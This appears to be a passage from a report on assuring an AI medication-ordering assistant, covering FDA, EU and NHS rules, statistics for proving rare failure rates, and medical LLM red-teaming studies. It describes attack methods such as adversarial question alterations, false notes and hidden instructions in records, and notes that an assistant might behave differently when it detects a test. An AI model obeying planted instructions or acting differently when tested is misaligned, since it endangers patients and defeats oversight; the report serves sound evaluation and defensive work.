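FDA's guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. A manufacturer can describe future changes in its application, along with the tests each one must pass, and then make those changes without applying again. The potassium assistant's plan might allow a new model version that passes an agreed set of cases. The plan would not help if the model's supplier changed the model without telling the manufacturer.

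US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. FDA's 2025 cybersecurity guidance also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. It advises manufacturers to judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it rather than by how often attacks have happened. The tampering clause above follows the same reasoning.

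Some decision-support software falls outside device rules altogether. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* lists the four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently

A potassium assistant that places orders on its own does more than recommend. One that drafts orders for a doctor might qualify, and FDA made this easier in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA also removed passages that treated automation bias and time pressure as reasons to regulate such software.

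That removal is hard to reconcile with the trials in which clinicians followed wrong advice. A hospital could buy the drafting version without FDA review, and a doctor might sign off on many of its errors. The hospital's contract would then contain the main limit on those errors.

FDA is also considering a new approach to generative AI, but its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, neither sets nor proposes policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the director of the responsible FDA centre has said that the goal is formal guidance.

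The paper would rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of full autonomy, so the potassium assistant would be in the top category if it acted without supervision. Manufacturers would test the finished device on benchmarks and then confirm the results with clinical evidence, for example from shadow deployment, in which the system runs on real cases without affecting care.

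Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should develop the specifications behind their acceptance criteria (the results a device must achieve to pass). She argues that this question should come before risk categories and test methods. The objection is strong because a benchmark score means little until someone decides which failures count and how many are acceptable. Manufacturers also have little precedent to follow. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

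### ISO 14971 and UK standards

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to list hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and add controls where the combined risk is too high. It also requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what those criteria should be.

Lenz compares the FDA's two-part rating to this method, with autonomy in place of probability. The comparison is limited because two assistants that both place orders unsupervised have the same autonomy, even if one is wrong once in 100 orders and the other once in 10,000. Autonomy can help determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but someone still has to measure the error rate.

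The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. In England, two NHS standards apply to health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a named clinician responsible for safety. DCB0160 is unusual in placing these duties on the hospital as well as the supplier. The NHS has also asked suppliers for a recent penetration test as part of its purchasing criteria. These tests usually cover conventional weaknesses, so a hospital has to ask separately for tests that use false notes and hidden instructions.

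| Text | Status | Who sets the error rate | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, from August 2028 for medical devices | Manufacturer, before testing | Requires defences but does not prescribe a test |
| FDA, AI device software | Draft in July 2026 | Manufacturer | Refers to AI-specific threats |
| FDA, planned changes | Final guidance | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Not its main subject |
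| FDA, device cybersecurity | Final guidance, alongside a law | Not its subject | Recommends penetration tests |
| FDA, decision support | Final guidance | Nobody, if the software is exempt | None for exempt software |
| ISO 14971 | International standard | Manufacturer | Sets no specific test |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | NHS standards in England | Manufacturer and hospital | Separate NHS criteria ask for a penetration test |

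### Should regulators fix the numbers?

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that they would stop manufacturers from choosing a limit their product already meets. If a requirement uses a word like "appropriate" instead, one supplier might accept one severe failure in every 100 results, while another accepts only one in every 10,000 for the same task. A large hospital might notice the difference, but a small one may have nobody with the time or training to check.

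Regulators can set numerical requirements when the task is narrow. US rules for one class of continuous glucose monitor require manufacturers to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 87 per cent of readings are within 20 per cent of the true blood value. The FDA also writes rules for narrow types of software. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists an order covering risks such as algorithm failure and false positives in software that analyses images from swallowed cameras. Ordering potassium from a protocol is a similarly narrow task.

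Language models are often much less narrow. The FDA discussion paper, quoted by DHInsights, warns that methods designed for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) reports that the paper also compares these systems with clinicians, who are not tested on every situation they might meet. This comparison is not an argument against fixed numerical requirements, because medical licensing exams have pass marks too. It also makes exam-style testing look safer than it is. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models' exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help. A flaw in one model can also affect every ward that uses it.

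The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part rating and notes that products range from information tools for patients to systems that start clinical orders. It warns that a framework poorly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools. FDA has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

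A more serious difficulty is that an overall error rate depends on the mix of patients, as does the guarantee of conformal prediction. The same potassium assistant could meet a fixed limit on a general ward and exceed it on a kidney ward. A supplier could also pass by testing mostly on easy cases. Separate limits for each patient group would solve most of this problem.

A fixed limit can also exclude a system that improves on current care. If the assistant cuts the doctors' error rate from 3 per cent to 2, as in the earlier example, a limit of 1 per cent would exclude it and leave patients with the higher rate. It therefore makes sense to compare the rate of ordinary errors with the rate in current care, and to set an absolute limit only for severe errors, such as overdoses.

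On balance, the case for fixed numerical requirements is convincing for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, provided that regulators review the numbers as systems improve. For a chatbot that answers any medical question, a single error rate would depend almost entirely on which questions the tester chose. Regulators could instead define severe failure, set the test method, and require suppliers to publish the results.

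Some requirements don't need an error rate. If ordinary code blocks every order above 40 millimoles, the contract can require that no larger order leaves the assistant, and an engineer can check the rule by reading the code.

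## What tests can prove about rare and worst-case failures

The example contract for the potassium assistant allows at most one severe failure in 10,000 results, and no successful attack by two testers in ten working days. A tester can estimate the rate of severe failures in ordinary use from a sample of ordinary cases, but that sample provides very little evidence about whether a determined person can make the assistant fail.

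### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a hospital tests the assistant on n past results and finds no severe failure. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, an assistant with failure rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester calculates the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

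The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed, 95% confidence | Clean cases needed, 99% confidence |
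|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to eight AI test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Passing all 2,100 supports a claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 700, so these sets are adequate for testing common failures but far too small for rare ones. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but the mathematics is standard.

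An assistant that passes a test at the 95 per cent confidence level can have much less than a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Suppose suppliers submit 100 assistants, of which 90 fail on exactly 1 per cent of results and ten never fail. Four or five of the 90 will pass a 299-case test by luck, along with all ten good ones. About 31 per cent of the assistants that pass will therefore have the failure rate the test was supposed to rule out.

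A good system can also easily fail this test. An assistant with a severe failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 29,956 cases without a severe failure. The hospital could allow one failure and still support the claim, but it would then need about 47,400 cases.

Pharmacists would also have to agree on the right answer for each case, which would take about 1,000 hours for 30,000 cases at two minutes each. Testing the contract's separate limit for patients with kidney disease would require six years of those patients' results, at about 5,000 a year.

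Pan, Hong and Xie recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where serious failures are most likely. In the earlier example, 40 of every 1,000 low results came from patients whose kidney disease appeared only in an old note. If the assistant handles 3,000 such cases without a severe failure, the upper limit on the severe failure rate for this group is 1 in 1,000, so the group would add at most 1 severe failure in 25,000 low results. Testing only this group takes far fewer cases, but gives no information about the other 96 per cent of low results.

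### Related cases count for less

The rule of three assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Ten results from one patient are not, because an assistant that misreads the patient's notes may get all ten wrong. If the n cases come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The correlation is 0 if the outcomes in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The table shows a clean test of 300 cases, ten from each of 30 patients.

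| Correlation | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Kaur warns that putting this number into the rule of three gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate r, because every case had the same outcome. The tester has to take r from an earlier test that found failures, or be cautious and count each patient once. If the ward's patients have five results each and r is 0.1, the hospital needs about 42,000 cases without a failure instead of 30,000.

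The MedToolFault study of faulty tools ran 127,861 evaluations, but its 255 test tasks came from only 88 groups of patients. If one system had passed that many evaluations of those tasks without a failure, the rule for independent cases would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 in 43,000. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each patient group, the effective sample size falls to about 875 and the limit rises to 1 in 290. Testing new patients would lower this limit much more than rerunning the same tasks, because reruns cannot raise the effective sample size above 880, the number of groups divided by the correlation.

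The upper limit also depends on what is counted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method of evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms in 20 separate components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once under each operating condition gives 54 units from the same experiment and lowers the limit to 5.4 per cent. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components, the more cautious choice.

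### When somebody is trying to cause a failure

The rule of three doesn't apply to an attacker's individual attempts, because the attacker learns from each one. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 wordings, each based on the reply to the last.

The contract's test of deliberate attacks is weak statistical evidence. If the two testers work separately and neither breaks the system, the chance that a similar third tester would succeed could still be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The hospital would need 299 independent campaigns, all unsuccessful, to bring that limit below 1 per cent, and no hospital could afford that many.

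A failed attack can be informative if the tester would probably have beaten a weak system. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a method succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the method instead succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable systems, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe systems is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is acceptable.

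The hospital could check its testers by giving them, without warning, a copy of the assistant with a known weakness, such as obeying any order written in the notes. If they miss the weakness, their failure to break the real assistant is not good evidence that it is safe. The check works less well if the real assistant behaves differently when it detects a test.

If testers can repeat a successful attack, they have proved that the failure is possible, even if many earlier attempts did not work, but they have not shown how often it will happen.

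### The DAS study

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, automated it with a framework called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic) and tested 15 models for robustness, privacy, bias and false statements. The preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), describes the method in detail and includes a sixteenth model in the robustness test.

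For each model, that test started with 100 medical exam questions the model had answered correctly. A controlling model, OpenAI's o3, could alter the questions in six ways.

| Alteration | What changes | Does the right answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right option | Yes |
| Question inversion | The question asks for all the wrong options | Yes |
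| Physiological impossibility | A measurement becomes impossible, such as a temperature of 48°C, and a new option says so | Yes |
| Choice expansion | The question has eight or nine options instead of four or five | No |
| Narrative distraction | The case includes irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness | No |
| Cognitive bait | Three sentences hint at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that most colleagues prefer it | No |

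The controller picked one or two alterations to the question and read the model's answer. If the answer was still right, the controller went back to the original question and tried different alterations. It had up to five attempts, could combine more alterations in the last two, and stopped at the first wrong answer.

The median model eventually gave a wrong answer to 94 per cent of the questions. Commercial models averaged 86.7 per cent and open models 98 per cent. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69 per cent.

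Two board-certified physicians checked samples of 100 altered questions without knowing the models' answers. They judged 96 per cent of the inverted questions valid, along with 97 per cent of those with impossible values and 86 per cent of those with extra options. Physicians also checked the automated graders used for free-text answers.

### What the 94 per cent measures

The 94 per cent is the share of questions for which the controller found at least one alteration that led to a wrong answer, not the share of altered questions that models got wrong. If each attempt had an independent 43 per cent chance of causing a wrong answer, at least one of five attempts would do so on 94 per cent of questions. Most models failed within three attempts, so the true rate per attempt was probably higher, perhaps around 60 per cent, which is still high but much lower than 94 per cent.

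Many of the failures were also on different questions from the ones the models had answered correctly. A doctor who knows the best treatment for a disease may still miss one of four wrong treatments when asked to list them all, and DAS counts an incomplete list as wrong. Inversion was the most effective single alteration, with a success rate of 60 per cent on average. Pan, Jian and colleagues argue that it exposes models that memorise rather than understand. That may be true, but inverted questions are also harder, and the study doesn't report how often doctors get them wrong.

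The test also included an instruction that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone lowered the median score from 86 to 80 per cent, and cut the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35 per cent. The preprint describes the starting questions as ones each model answered correctly in their original form, so the instruction may account for part of those three models' failure rate.

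Flawed questions probably raised the result too. The controller kept trying until the model's answer differed from the answer key, so it was more likely to stop on a question with a wrong key. Flawed questions could therefore make up a larger share of the recorded failures than of the physicians' samples.

The result on open-ended cases avoids some of these problems. The team used 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. For each case, an attacking model selected a criterion that the tested model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and altered the case once to make the tested model fail that criterion. The six best models failed on an average of 76 per cent of cases. This is more worrying than the exam result because it took only one attempt. But the attacking model had access to the marking criterion,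 which few patients or nurses would know, and it selected the most damaging change it could find.

The team ranks its alterations by how plausible they are in a clinic, with data-entry mistakes at the top and inverted questions near the bottom. Its failure rates, like those from other searches for damaging wording, do not estimate how often a model would fail on a ward.

### A study with much higher scores

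Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) also call their test red-teaming in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, but their results look far better. Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios, some with misleading or missing details, and the team tested 11 models on a random 690 of them. Each response received a score from 0 to 1 on a seven-part marking scheme.

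| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

All the authors work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells AI software for healthcare. The paper does not identify the maker of X-BAI, the top-scoring model, and has no competing-interests statement. GPT-5, which came second, graded the responses, including its own. The scores may still be right, but a hospital should want an independent team to repeat the test before relying on the ranking.

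The two studies don't contradict each other. Both tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models can't explain most of the difference between their results.

| | DAS, exam questions | Feier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cases | Only questions that the model had answered correctly | The same 690 scenarios for every model |
| Who chooses the difficulty | A model that reacts to each answer | Clinicians, before the test |
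| Attempts per case | Up to five | One |
| Scoring | Right or wrong | Partial credit from 0 to 1 |

One system could produce both kinds of result. Suppose each version of a question has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a failure. Testing one version of each question would find failures in 3 per cent of questions, while searching through 100 versions of each would find at least one failure in 95 per cent of questions.

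Feier and colleagues argue that the lowest score and the spread of scores are better guides to safety than the average. An average can indeed conceal a severe failure: Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. However, the lowest score depends on a single response, and it can only stay the same or fall as scenarios are added. X-BAI never scored zero, but this is limited evidence that it never would. The upper limit on its rate of zeros would be 0.4 per cent if the 690 scenarios were independent, or about 2 per cent if scores within each of the study's 150 or so subcategories rose and fell together.

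### Leaked questions and grading errors

A test without failures proves much less if the model has already seen the questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance* that many medical benchmarks come from public exams, which may be in the models' training data. If half of 299 failure-free cases had been in the training data, only about 150 would count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate would double to 2 per cent.

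DAS generates new versions of its questions each time. However, its starting questions are public, and the team accepts that developers could train models to resist its particular alterations. The contract's test avoids both problems by using past cases that the supplier has not seen. These cases become less useful if the hospital sends the supplier every failed case and then reuses those cases to test the repaired version.

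Grading errors also limit what a test can prove. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader recognises only a share s of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n cases with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). With a grader that misses half of all failures, 299 such cases support a claim that the failure rate is under 2 per cent, instead of under 1 per cent.

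False alarms from the grader inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 correct orders. In 30,000 cases, it would report about 30 false failures and three real ones, so a pharmacist has to review every reported failure.

The automated graders in these studies are not accurate enough to measure rare failures. The DAS privacy grader agreed with physicians on 186 of 200 responses. That is accurate enough to measure a failure rate of 86 per cent, but a grader that is wrong 7 per cent of the time can't confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. The DAS detector of false medical statements was right on 81.9 per cent of 260 test responses, and the team adjusted its results accordingly.

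In the study by Feier and colleagues, people reviewed 760 responses, about 10 per cent of the total. They found that GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step, for example in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. The reviewers saw every high-risk scenario but only a sample of the routine ones, so similar errors may remain in the other 90 per cent.

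For orders, a hospital can avoid much of this by having ordinary software compare each order with the answer that pharmacists agreed.

### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant is in use, every new result can add evidence if the hospital finds out whether the order was right. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend a standard engineering routine in which staff report each failure, investigate its cause, correct it and check whether the failure rate has fallen. A count of failures is not enough by itself, as their example shows. Four companies testing self-driving cars in California recorded 479 occasions when a car left autonomous mode, and ranking the companies by number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

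Staff reports alone will underestimate the error rate because people don't notice every error. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells companies not to use them to estimate how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only after the drug goes on sale, the guidance tells companies to use the rule of three with the number of patients in the earlier trials. This method can make some side effects look more common than they are.

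The hospital could instead have a pharmacist check 100 randomly chosen decisions a week, including decisions to order nothing. If a year of checks found no severe failure, the upper limit on the severe failure rate would be about 1 in 1,700. That limit is too weak to confirm the contract's limit of 1 in 10,000, but the checks don't depend on anybody noticing a problem first.

Monitoring can also be slow to detect that a system has got worse. Suppose an update raises the assistant's severe failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or about one a week. If staff notice 30 per cent of these failures, they would need about ten weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing even one. By then, about ten patients would have experienced a severe failure. The hospital should therefore add automatic alerts, such as one for any patient whose potassium rises above the normal range after the assistant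 orders a dose.

Frequent updates make rare failures even harder to rule out. If the supplier changes the model every month, each version handles only about 4,200 results. Even if the hospital checked all of them and found no severe failures, it could claim only that the severe failure rate for that version was under 1 in 1,400. Results from earlier versions help only if the hospital has reason to believe the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

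### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument from evidence to a safety claim, including the assumptions it depends on. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a version called a reliability case, whose evidence expires when the model, its reference sources or its tools change. Their worked example is self-driving cars. In a case for the potassium assistant, the safety claim might be that the assistant causes fewer than 1 severe failure in 10,000 results on the ten general wards.

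| Part of the argument | Evidence | Main assumption | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures are rare on ordinary results | 42,000 past results with no severe failure | Future patients resemble past ones | The model, instructions or protocol change |
| No order exceeds 40 millimoles | An engineer has read the code that blocks larger orders | Every order passes through that code | The ordering software changes |
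| A lost connection doesn't duplicate an order | Fault injection, including late orders | The tests cover the faults that really occur | The hospital changes a server or connection |
| False notes don't cause an overdose | Two testers failed, after finding a planted weakness | Real attackers have similar skill and access | Somebody discovers a new kind of attack |

The table makes gaps easier to find. For example, a reviewer might point out that the engineer's evidence covers the size of each order but not the combined dose of two smaller orders for the same patient. The hospital would then need another rule limiting the patient's total daily dose.

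Multiplying figures from different parts of an assurance case can give the wrong failure rate. If the assistant makes a severe error on 1 result in 1,000 and a pharmacist catches 90 per cent of all errors, the rate of uncaught severe errors is 1 in 10,000 only if the pharmacist also catches 90 per cent of the severe ones. Pan, Hong and Xie give the same warning about systems of several AI agents, because agents built on the same model often fail together.

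Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if its stated confidence is higher than its evidence supports, but is not sure that anyone can apply this rule to cases that mix numbers with expert judgement. The potassium assistant's case mixes both. The 42,000 results support a numerical limit, while the testers' failure to break the assistant supports only a judgement about attackers like them. The hospital should state these conclusions separately.

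The hospital should also ask somebody outside the project to look for reasons the claim might be false, because a supplier can easily choose evidence that supports it. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineer's reading of the code still applies, but the past results and the testers' findings do not. Until the hospital repeats those tests, the assistant could go back to drafting orders for a doctor to sign.
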